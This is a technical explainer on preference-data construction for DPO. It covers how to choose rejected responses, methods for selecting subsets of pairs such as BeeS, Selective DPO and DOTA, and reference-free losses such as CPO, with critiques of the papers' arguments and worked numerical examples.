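4. With up to about ten samples, take the lowest remaining response as rejected. With many more, take the one nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, or the lowest of five drawn at random.
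5. Drop the prompt if the gap is so small that a second reward model might reverse the order.
6. If several pairs have similar gaps, prefer the one with the highest DCRM or the most similar lengths. For chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

Removing broken responses matters most when $k$ is small. Suppose eight responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so $\mu-2\sigma$ is about 0 and the rule selects the last response, whose reward is closest to that value. If the last response had repeated one phrase to the end and scored −3.0, the standard deviation would be 1.19 and $\mu-2\sigma$ would be −2.3. The rule would still select the broken response, because its own score inflated the standard deviation.

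Some faults become visible only during or after training.

| Sign | Likely fault in the pairs | Seen by |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near its starting value | The two responses are too similar | Xiao and colleagues |
| Loss falls quickly, but benchmarks do not improve | Rejected responses are too obviously bad, or style reveals the label | Xiao and colleagues; Curci and colleagues |
| Both log-probabilities fall, and scores drop below the SFT model's | Both responses are far better than the model's own | Geng and colleagues |
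| Answers become much longer | Chosen responses are usually longer | Ettinger and colleagues |

A short training run with all the labels reversed gives clearer evidence of badly chosen pairs than falling log-probabilities, which also occur in successful DPO runs. If the reversed labels help as much as the original ones, the model is not learning from the intended difference between the responses. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and with the labels reversed it fell to 63.2.

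## Selecting a subset of the pairs

A developer with a finished preference dataset doesn't have to train on all of it. Some pairs are mislabelled, others teach the policy only what it already does, and a few may be too hard for it to learn from. An early method, filtered DPO (2024), used an external reward model to remove low-quality pairs. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such filters treat quality as a property of the pair alone, although a pair that helps one model can harm another. Later methods therefore also score pairs with a language model, often the one in training. These methods differ in which scores they select for, and some keep the pairs that others discard.

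### Why label errors shrink what the model learns

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) justify selection in *Less is More* with an argument about "parameter shrinkage". Suppose the better response in a pair leads by 2 points of reward, so that labellers without errors would prefer it 88% of the time. If an error in each comparison raises or lowers that lead by 2 with equal probability, the preference rate becomes 98% in half the cases and 50% in the other half, or 74% on average. A model fitted to these labels infers a lead of about 1.05 instead of 2. The estimate shrinks because the logistic curve flattens near 1, so an upward error adds less probability than an equal downward error removes.

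Keeping only pairs with a large measured lead raises the inferred lead instead of shrinking it, because these are more often pairs in which error raised the measured lead. If the developer keeps only pairs with a measured lead above 3, the preference rate is 98% and the inferred lead is 4. Deng and colleagues call this effect inflation and want it to offset the shrinkage, but it can overshoot, as it does here. They add that training on clearly separated pairs needs regularisation or early stopping.

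The argument doesn't establish that dropping pairs is the only remedy, because a lower beta also lets the policy's margins grow further for the same labels. But lowering beta has risks too. When Deng and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 on 6,000 high-margin pairs, two models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than 10 points.

### Combining two margins

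BeeS, the method in *Less is More*, scores every pair in two ways. The external margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, according to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The implicit margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin, as in the DPO loss but without beta. Here the policy is a small language model after a short DPO run, and the reference is the same model before the run.

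1. Train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.
2. Compute both margins for every pair.
3. Convert each margin $m_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combine the two:

$$p_i=\frac{\min(\max(m_i,L),U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

4. Train the target model on the pairs with the highest $P$.

The lower bound $L$ is −2, and the upper bound $U$ lies near the top of the observed margins. With $U$ = 8, a margin of 0 gives a probability of only 0.2, and only a margin above 3 counts in the pair's favour. A high margin from one source can compensate for a fairly low one from the other. Margins of 7 and 2 give $P$ = 0.86, slightly more than the 0.84 for two margins of 5. Deng and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as strict because, they say, a low margin from either source demotes the pair.

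The implicit and external margins correlate only weakly, which is the reason for using both. In tests with 2,000 selected pairs, each margin used alone did worse than random selection on at least one dataset. On Reddit summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave a win rate of 31%, compared with 47% for random pairs and 83% for BeeS. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest external margins gave 82%, compared with 84% for random pairs.

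The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3 8B after training on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of each dataset. In the on-policy version of UltraFeedback, both responses come from the Instruct model.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, SFT model | UltraFeedback, Instruct model | On-policy version, SFT model | On-policy version, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
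| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

Deng and colleagues summarise their results, which also cover Mistral and Qwen models, as gains of 3% to 8% over the full dataset. That range matches the larger of the two benchmark gains for each model, but neither version of the benchmark gives it alone. Across the seven comparisons, BeeS gained 0.2 to 8.0 points in the length-controlled score and 1.8 to 5.5 points in the raw win rate. On UltraFeedback, it beat the implicit margin alone by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

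Selecting a subset of the pairs shortens the final training run. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback took about nine hours on four A100 GPUs, and training on a tenth of the pairs should take about an hour. The developer must still run the reward model and both versions of the small model over the whole dataset.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure how hard a pair is by how late in training a model learns it. They recorded the step after which the model reliably favoured the chosen response, for 300 held-out pairs in 40 runs with four models. The order was similar across runs, even when the training data differed. Checking every pair after each update is too expensive for a full dataset, so their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss instead:

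1. Split the dataset randomly into halves and train one helper model on each half with ordinary DPO. Do this three times, which gives six helpers.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the three helpers that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Keep the half of the dataset with the lowest average loss, and train the target model on it from easy to hard.

The helper models alone require as much training as three full DPO runs. On UltraFeedback, the method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 27.1 for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 24.9 for Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the easy pairs instead of sorting them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

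Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Keeping 64% of a 7,000-pair dataset worked best for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. They also reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, saw no improvement, and inferred that label errors were not the main cause.

This last test is weak because reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, which would be a serious fault, reversing them all would leave 70% mislabelled. Some of the hardest examples that Gao and colleagues print are mislabelled. In one, a rambling answer is chosen over the correct one-word reply.

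### Larger or smaller margins

Selective DPO also selects pairs by margin. The validation loss of a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implicit margin under the helpers, so the pairs with the lowest loss have the largest implicit margins. Gao and colleagues therefore agree with Deng and colleagues on keeping the pairs with the largest margins.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the reverse. They score each pair with a model already trained on preferences and keep the 10% with the smallest implicit margins. They argue that a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so a model learns little from well-separated pairs. They report that training on the selected 10% beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of comparisons, which covered both DPO and reward-model training.

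Their argument assumes that margins are at least zero, but the rule ranks margins by signed value, so it selects the pairs with the most negative margins first. In those pairs, the scoring model gives the rejected response a higher score than the chosen one. Deng and colleagues found that training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs. The scoring models may explain part of the conflict, since Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on only 2,000 pairs. A rule that favours negative margins is still risky on a dataset with many wrong labels.

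Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to reconcile the two positions. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the implicit margin multiplied by beta equals the difference in rewards. The distance still to go is therefore a natural measure of what a pair can teach:

$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

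Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward. A pair scores highly if its two responses differ greatly in $r$ but hardly at all in $\hat r_\theta$.

Taking absolute values guards against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score is 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that score, so the pair appears very valuable. With absolute values, the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Absolute values also remove pairs in which the reward model is right and the policy is badly wrong, because the margins are the same in both kinds of pair.

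The DPO implicit reward is zero for every response before training starts, so Huang and colleagues substitute the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta. This is the reward used in SimPO, a reference-free method. The equality at the optimum doesn't hold for this substitute, so the derivation only motivates the formula. The user must also tune beta to put the two terms on a comparable scale.

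### Five pairs under five rules

Suppose a developer can keep two of the five invented pairs below. For simplicity, both margins are on the same scale, and BeeS uses the bounds −2 and 8.

| Pair | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS probability | $M_{AP}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear answer over a confused one | 4 | 5 | 0.78 | −1 |
| B: a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem over a wrong one | 7 | 1 | 0.79 | 6 |
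| C: a long wrong answer over a short correct one (label wrong) | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| D: two nearly equal answers | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| E: a plain answer over one full of emojis | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | −6 |

Each rule selects a different combination:

| Rule | Keeps |
|---|---|
| Largest external margins | B and C |
| Largest implicit margins (Selective DPO, if its helpers gave these margins) | A and E |
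| BeeS | A and B |
| Smallest signed implicit margins (Qi and colleagues) | C and D |
| Largest $M_{AP}$ | B and D |

The external rule keeps C, which is mislabelled, because the reward model made the same mistake as the labeller. The implicit rule leaves out C, but it uses one of its two places on a pair that differs in style and omits the mathematics problem. Ranking by $M_{AP}$ also leaves out C, but its second pick has to be a near-tie because the policy has already learned A and E.

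### Measuring a pair's influence

A more direct approach is to estimate whether training on a pair would improve the policy on other pairs. Zhang and colleagues do this by computing the dot product of the DPO loss gradient for one training pair and the average gradient over a set of validation pairs. If the dot product is positive, a small gradient step on the training pair also lowers the validation loss.

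They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs in this way for two models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, then divided the pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at telling chosen from rejected responses in unseen pairs. Training on the highest third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, because the models widened the margins of a few pairs while narrowing those of many others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

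This may resolve the dispute over margins. Implicit margins correlate with influence, at up to 0.67, so a rule that selects pairs from either extreme may select noise or pairs that cause overfitting. Deng and colleagues may have avoided the worst part of the range by removing outliers before they selected the pairs with the largest single-source margins.

Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 GPU for the 1-billion-parameter model. At that speed, all of UltraFeedback would take at least three days. Zhang and colleagues therefore score pairs with two quantities that need no gradients. One is the implicit margin. The other is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a second model trained on the validation pairs. Scoring the same 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes, not counting the training of the second model. They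 report that selecting pairs with both quantities improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on the full data, while using 50% to 64% of the pairs.

Scores from one model may not be suitable for choosing another model's training pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that two language models needed different subsets to do well. Gao and colleagues got slightly worse results for a 7-billion-parameter model when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs.

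### Choosing prompts before generating responses

All these methods need finished pairs. In online DPO, where the policy generates new responses in every round, selecting pairs afterwards saves training time but does not reduce the computation needed for generation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid most of that computation in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026) with DOTA, a system that selects which prompts are worth answering.

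1. The policy answers 3% of the prompts, and a reward model turns the answers into pairs. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors, learns from these pairs to place each prompt close to the pair it produces.
2. A clustering algorithm groups all the prompts by these vectors, into 125 clusters for HH-RLHF.
3. DOTA picks the cluster with the highest score, generates pairs for a few of its prompts, and updates the score. It repeats this until it has pairs for 30% of the prompts.
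4. The policy trains on the new pairs and becomes the reference model for the next of three rounds.

A cluster's score is the average "preference perplexity" of its pairs plus a bonus for clusters that DOTA has rarely sampled. Preference perplexity is $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the policy margin with its sign reversed, so DOTA favours prompts on which the policy assigns a higher probability to the worse answer.

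The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with prompts from HH-RLHF, averaged over three runs.

| Pairs used in each round | Compute, relative to random | Nine benchmarks with fixed answers | Four chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 36.7 | – |
| Random 30% | 1.0 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| BeeS, best 30% | 1.9 | 41.6 | 60.0 |
| All | 3.4 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| DOTA, 30% | 1.03 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

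On two Qwen3 models, DOTA roughly matched training on the full dataset with less than a third of the compute, scoring 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the fixed-answer benchmarks.

The theory behind the score is less convincing than the results. The DOTA paper shows that when the policy stays close to the reference model, every pair weight is about 0.5, and concludes that a larger preference perplexity means a larger gradient. But the gradient then depends on how quickly the log-ratio changes with the parameters, which can't be determined from the log-ratio's current size. The score also depends on length. If both responses have an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, a pair with a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one scores 40, while a pair of equal lengths scores 0. DOTA may therefore be biased towards prompts whose chosen responses are long.

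### Tests for a selection claim

A selected subset should first beat a random subset of the same size, since a random tenth of a redundant dataset may do nearly as well as the whole. BeeS beats random selection by 5 to 10 points in the table above. Huang and colleagues trained with the SimPO loss on the best 40% of their pairs by $M_{AP}$ and beat a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. In a later experiment, they added 10,000 selected pairs with rewritten prompts to a starting set. With SimPO, Llama scored 43.8, compared with 35.8 when they added 10,000 ordinary pairs instead. With DPO, it scored 42.8 with the selected pairs and 42.7 with the ordinary ones, so the benefit of selection can depend on the loss.

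The number of training steps is harder to control. Deng and colleagues made two passes over every dataset, so the full set received ten times as many updates as the 10% subsets. If those extra updates overtrained the model, a smaller set would win for that reason alone. This was at least part of the explanation on the Reddit summaries, where even 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset, 47% to 37%. Random pairs also beat the full set on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model, though only by 83% to 81%. For Llama 3 8B, however, random subsets of 6,000 pairs did worse than the full set in all four comparisons, so fewer updates alone cannot account for BeeS's lead there. A full-data run stopped after the same number of updates would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of pairs. For Selective DPO, the main DPO scores come from an earlier paper, but Gao and colleagues also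 plotted performance throughout their own runs, and easy pairs led there too.

Selecting pairs with a scoring model that favours the same kinds of answers as the judge can raise a chat score without improving the answers. GPT-4 supplied the original UltraFeedback ratings, the small model in BeeS was trained on those labels, and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2. Training on the full dataset also links the labels to the judge, but selection may strengthen that link. The evidence for DOTA is better on this point because its gains over random selection appear on questions with fixed answers. The gains also persisted with a weaker reward model and with three other judges.

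Length inflates some of the reported gains. Gao and colleagues' headline improvement of 9% to 16% for Selective DPO is in raw win rates. With length controlled, the gains were 6.7 and 12.0 points, and they acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. DOTA's chat scores have no reported length control.

These comparisons also fail to separate the effect of selecting for a large margin from the effect of selecting better chosen responses. A pair with a large external margin often has an unusually good chosen response, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap between the two responses. Showing that the margin itself helps would require comparing subsets whose chosen responses have the same average reward.

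On GSM8K, which the selection rule did not target, Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO for all four models. The drop was small for Gemma and Qwen and 6 points for Llama. Mistral scored 40.7 after SFT, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Part of Mistral's decline was due to format, since it often gave the right answer in conversational form, which the benchmark scored as wrong.

### Errors and rare cases

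Gao and colleagues attribute the rest of Mistral's loss to the difficulty filter removing hard pairs, many of them mathematical. In their examples, pairs around the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but included tasks such as adding large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. Wrong labels were common only among the very hardest pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's GSM8K score back to 28.6 and raised its average over six benchmarks above that of ordinary DPO.

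Selection mostly removes errors when an independent check also rejects the labels of the low-scoring pairs, but it removes needed cases when the scoring model is weak at the task. Pair C in the example could be an error or a needed case, because its margins would be the same if its chosen answer were correct and the scoring model had learned a common misconception. For mathematics and code, one can check the answers directly. For other tasks, relabelling a sample of the discarded pairs gives an estimate of how many were wrong.

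Counting the pairs that remain in each task and language takes even less work. If 500 of 10,000 pairs are in languages other than English and 90% of them fall in the harder half, a filter that drops that half leaves 50 among 5,000, reducing their share from 5% to 1%. Ranking pairs within each task or language and keeping the same proportion of each group prevents this. The UltraMix team had to restore mathematics and coding pairs for a similar reason. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) selects pairs specifically to reduce the loss of earlier abilities during preference training.

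A developer can also keep doubtful pairs but require a smaller policy margin on them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss, so the required margin shrinks as the two ratings get closer. Averaged over three starting models, this method beat DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. It requires ratings as well as labels, and a pair with a wrong label and a confident but wrong rating would still push the policy in the wrong direction.

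## Removing the reference model

The rating-based loss in the previous section sets a separate margin for each pair to reach. Ordinary DPO does too, but it takes the margin from the reference model. CPO and other reference-free methods drop that model and require the same margin of every pair. This saves computation, but it also changes which pairs influence training most, and these can include mislabelled pairs.

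### What the reference model does in each update

The reference model enters the DPO gradient only through the pair weight, $\omega=\sigma\big(\beta(m_{\mathrm{ref}}-m_\theta)\big)$. It affects the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reference model as adjusting the data weights. A pair with a high reference margin keeps its weight for longer during training than a pair with a low one.

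Dropping the reference model removes the threshold it sets for each pair, but it does not remove any direct protection against bad responses missing from the dataset, because the DPO loss does not include those responses.

### Using a trained model as the reference

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with the same weight. Pre-DPO makes the initial weights differ:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or with SimPO, a reference-free method.
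2. Keep the result as the "guiding" reference model.
3. Go back to the SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guiding reference model.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and the first run raised the margin of one pair by 20 and lowered that of another by 10. In the second run, the first pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(2)$ = 0.88 and the second with $\sigma(-1)$ = 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned easily than to pairs that conflicted with the rest. The method is a softer version of Selective DPO, which discards the hardest pairs.

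The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guided by the DPO model | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guided by the SimPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain was 2.5 points here and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, where one of the eight comparisons showed a small loss. Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so Pan, Shen and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data with the two Llama models. These models scored 11.0 and 35.2, both lower than with Pre-DPO, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

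The explanation based on pair weights is plausible but not the only one. A guiding reference model has higher margins on most pairs, and the policy has to move further from the SFT model to match them. The paper reports higher pair weights at the end of training under Pre-DPO than under DPO as a sign of better data use, but raising the reference margin of any pair automatically raises its weight. The best beta was also 5 to 40 times larger than for ordinary DPO in three of the four settings. A larger beta makes the weights differ more between pairs, but it also holds the policy closer to the guiding model, so some of the gain may come from imitating an already improved model.

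Noisy data also poses a risk, because if the first run memorised a wrong label, the guide will give that pair a high weight in the second run. To see how a guide performs on unfamiliar pairs, Pan, Shen and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6, Pre-DPO with the guide from the same half 13.9, and Pre-DPO with the guide from the other half 12.9. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. Memorised errors therefore did not outweigh the benefit of using a guide trained on the same pairs, at least after one pass over the data, though most of the differences are small.

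### Premature satisfaction

A low reference margin can make DPO reduce a pair's weight before the policy favours the chosen response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with beta = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The policy still assigns the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. But its margin is 2 above the reference margin, so the DPO weight is only $\sigma(-2)$ = 0.12. Without a reference model, the weight would be $\sigma(1)$ = 0.73.

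They call this "premature satisfaction" and argue that it creates a mismatch between training and use, because the finished model generates text without using the reference model. A better reference model does not remove the problem. With a SimPO-trained Llama 3 8B model as the reference, about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs still had a negative reference margin.

The early stop can be correct under DPO's objective, however. The optimal policy margin is the reference margin plus the difference in rewards divided by beta. If the chosen response's lead in reward, divided by beta, is 2, the optimum in this example is −3 + 2 = −1. A negative margin is also not always a mistake. Yuan and colleagues did not correct margins for length, and a long good answer is often less probable than a short bad one. A model that generates text token by token never has to choose between the two complete answers. Some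 of the 45% are probably pairs of this kind.

HyPO (Hybrid-DPO) replaces the reference margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max(0,m_{\mathrm{ref}})$. (It is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples.) The loss treats pairs with a positive reference margin as DPO does, and pairs with a negative one as if there were no reference model. Since a pair's weight rises with its reference margin, HyPO gives each pair the larger of its DPO weight and its reference-free weight.

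Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT model with and without clipping, keeping everything else fixed. Clipping raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 28.8, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability from 55.9% to 60.4%. Clipping never lowers a pair's weight, so HyPO also gives pairs more weight overall than DPO does. Adding the same constant to every pair's required margin would show how much of the gain comes from this extra weight.

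The full version of HyPO reaches 34.7, but besides clipping it uses a SimPO-trained reference model and a constant extra margin of 10. Without that reference model the score is 29.3, and without the extra margin it is 33.2. Using a better reference model is essentially Pre-DPO's idea, and it requires a SimPO run first. The main comparison does not include ordinary DPO with the same reference model, so it is unclear how much clipping contributes to the final score.

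### CPO's contrast term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, remove the reference model from every pair by replacing it with a uniform distribution, which gives all responses the same probability. The two reference log-probabilities are then equal, so the reference margin is zero and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,m_\theta)$$

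This is the contrast term of CPO. The full loss adds a behaviour-cloning term, which the next section covers. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, which stays above 0.5 until the policy assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

Removing the reference model saves memory and processing time, though usually less than Xu, Sharaf and colleagues suggest. They say DPO needs twice as much of both because it stores and runs two models. However, the reference model is frozen, so it needs no gradients or optimiser state, which take up much of the memory in full fine-tuning. The backward pass through the policy takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so an extra forward pass through the reference model lengthens a training step by about a third.

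Since the pairs are fixed, a developer can also run the reference model once before training, store two log-probabilities per pair, and then unload it. The CPO experiments trained only 12 million parameters added to a 13-billion-parameter model, so a reference model could have shared the other parameters with the policy and needed almost no extra memory. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to prefer CPO only when these shortcuts are unavailable.

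### The upper-bound theorem

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the uniform reference. They imagine DPO with an ideal reference model $\pi_w$ that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses. Their theorem states that the contrast term is an upper bound on this ideal DPO loss, up to a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;\pi_w)+C\le\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U),\qquad C=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_w(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

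Here $U$ is the uniform distribution. Minimising the right-hand side would then also keep the ideal loss low, without anyone having to know $\pi_w$.

The proof assumes that $\pi_w(y_w\mid x)=1$ for every pair. Let $p$ be the ideal policy's probability of the rejected response. The ideal reference margin is then $-\log p$, and for one pair the left-hand side is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^{-\beta m_\theta}}{p^{\beta}}\right)+\beta\log p=\log\big(p^{\beta}+e^{-\beta m_\theta}\big)$$

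As $p$ is at most 1, this is no larger than $\log(1+e^{-\beta m_\theta})$, which is the contrast term.

The algebra is right, but the assumption makes the statement meaningless. If the chosen response has a probability of 1, every other response has a probability of 0, so $p=0$. The constant $C$ is then minus infinity, the ideal DPO loss is plus infinity, and their sum is undefined. If $p$ instead approaches zero, the left-hand side approaches $-\beta m_\theta$, and the theorem reduces to the true but unhelpful statement that the contrast term is never less than $-\beta m_\theta$. A loss equal to $-\beta m_\theta$ has no minimum and always gives every pair a weight of 1, so it isn't a sensible target to approximate.

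A weaker assumption rescues the inequality. For any reference model, subtracting $\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the DPO loss of a pair gives

$$\log\big(e^{-\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}}}+e^{-\beta m_\theta}\big)\le\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m_\theta}\big)\quad\text{whenever } m_{\mathrm{ref}}\ge 0$$

So the ideal policy only has to assign each chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This condition can fail for mislabelled pairs, because an ideal policy would often rank them the other way. It also fails whenever a good chosen response is less probable than the rejected one because it is longer.

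Even where the repaired bound holds, we can infer little about training from it. Both losses fall as the policy margin grows, but they can weight the same pair very differently. With beta = 0.1, an ideal reference margin of 30 and a policy margin of 0, ideal DPO gives a pair weight 0.95 and the contrast term gives it 0.5.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues also defend the uniform reference empirically. When they added the same behaviour-cloning term to ordinary DPO, the resulting model translated about as well as one trained with CPO, so the uniform reference did no visible harm in that setting. This supports the contrast term as a practical substitute, whether or not the theorem holds.

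### An exact derivation, and what it leaves out

There is a better theoretical justification, which needs no bound. If $N$ is the number of possible responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\log N-\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Penalising this divergence is therefore the same as rewarding entropy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) start from this objective, reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. Its optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the reward is $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ plus a constant for each prompt. As in the derivation of DPO, the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the result is exactly $-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$.

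They used the derivation to explain SimPO, but without SimPO's length normalisation and target margin, the formula is CPO's contrast term. That term is therefore the exact loss for a different objective, rather than an approximation to DPO's loss.

The optimal policy for that objective can put most of its probability on gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. At beta = 0.1, a good response would need a reward about 104 points higher than theirs to be as probable as all of them together, yet a lead of 3 points is enough for labellers to prefer a response 95% of the time. The derivation therefore justifies the loss as a way of fitting comparisons, but it doesn't explain why the trained model writes fluently. Fluency has to come from the SFT starting point, from limited training, or from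 a term such as behaviour cloning.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the same objective with online training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with the KL penalty worked well, but all three models with the entropy bonus quickly learned to exploit the reward model. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point, even at a learning rate 20 times lower. The smallest model improved at $10^{-7}$, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero.

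When the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus can reward further drift because it grows as the policy's own responses become less probable. With the sign of the bonus reversed, the smallest model trained stably at $10^{-6}$, but no setting worked reliably for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may partly explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable.

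These failures don't carry over directly to offline training, where the policy cannot search for new responses that the reward model overrates, and the reference model contributes only a margin for each pair. During a DPO run with the smallest model, Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference margins stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like SimPO's fixed target margin. They suggest this is why a reference-free loss can work offline. However, they plotted batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs, and that variation matters most when the data is noisy.

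### How wrong labels act without a reference model

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training starts from the SFT model. In one pair the model ranks the responses against the label by 30 nats, the unit of natural log-probability, so $m_\theta=-30$. In another it ranks them with the label by the same amount. The initial weights follow directly from the formulas:

| SFT model's ranking | DPO weight | Reference-free weight |
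|---|---|---|
| Against the label by 30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| With the label by 30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Without a reference model, the first pair starts with 20 times the weight of the second. It also keeps a high weight for longer, because its margin must rise by 60 before its weight falls to 0.05, compared with 30 under DPO.

A weight of 0.95 is desirable if the label is right and the model is wrong, because the pair then corrects a real mistake. But the pair gets the same weight if the label is wrong and the model is right, and training then pushes the model strongly towards an error.

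The balance depends on how good the model already is. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, every margin is either 30 or −30, and the model's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. Under DPO, mislabelled pairs have 20% of the total weight at the first step. Without a reference model, their share is larger whenever the model ranks pairs better than chance:

| Pairs in which the model ranks the better response higher | Share of initial weight on mislabelled pairs |
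|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 61% |

For example, if a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, 24% of all pairs are correctly labelled pairs that it ranks incorrectly, and 14% are mislabelled pairs that it ranks correctly. The loss gives nearly all the weight to these two groups. As the model improves, the first group shrinks and the second grows, so a reference-free loss is riskiest when a good model trains on poor labels.

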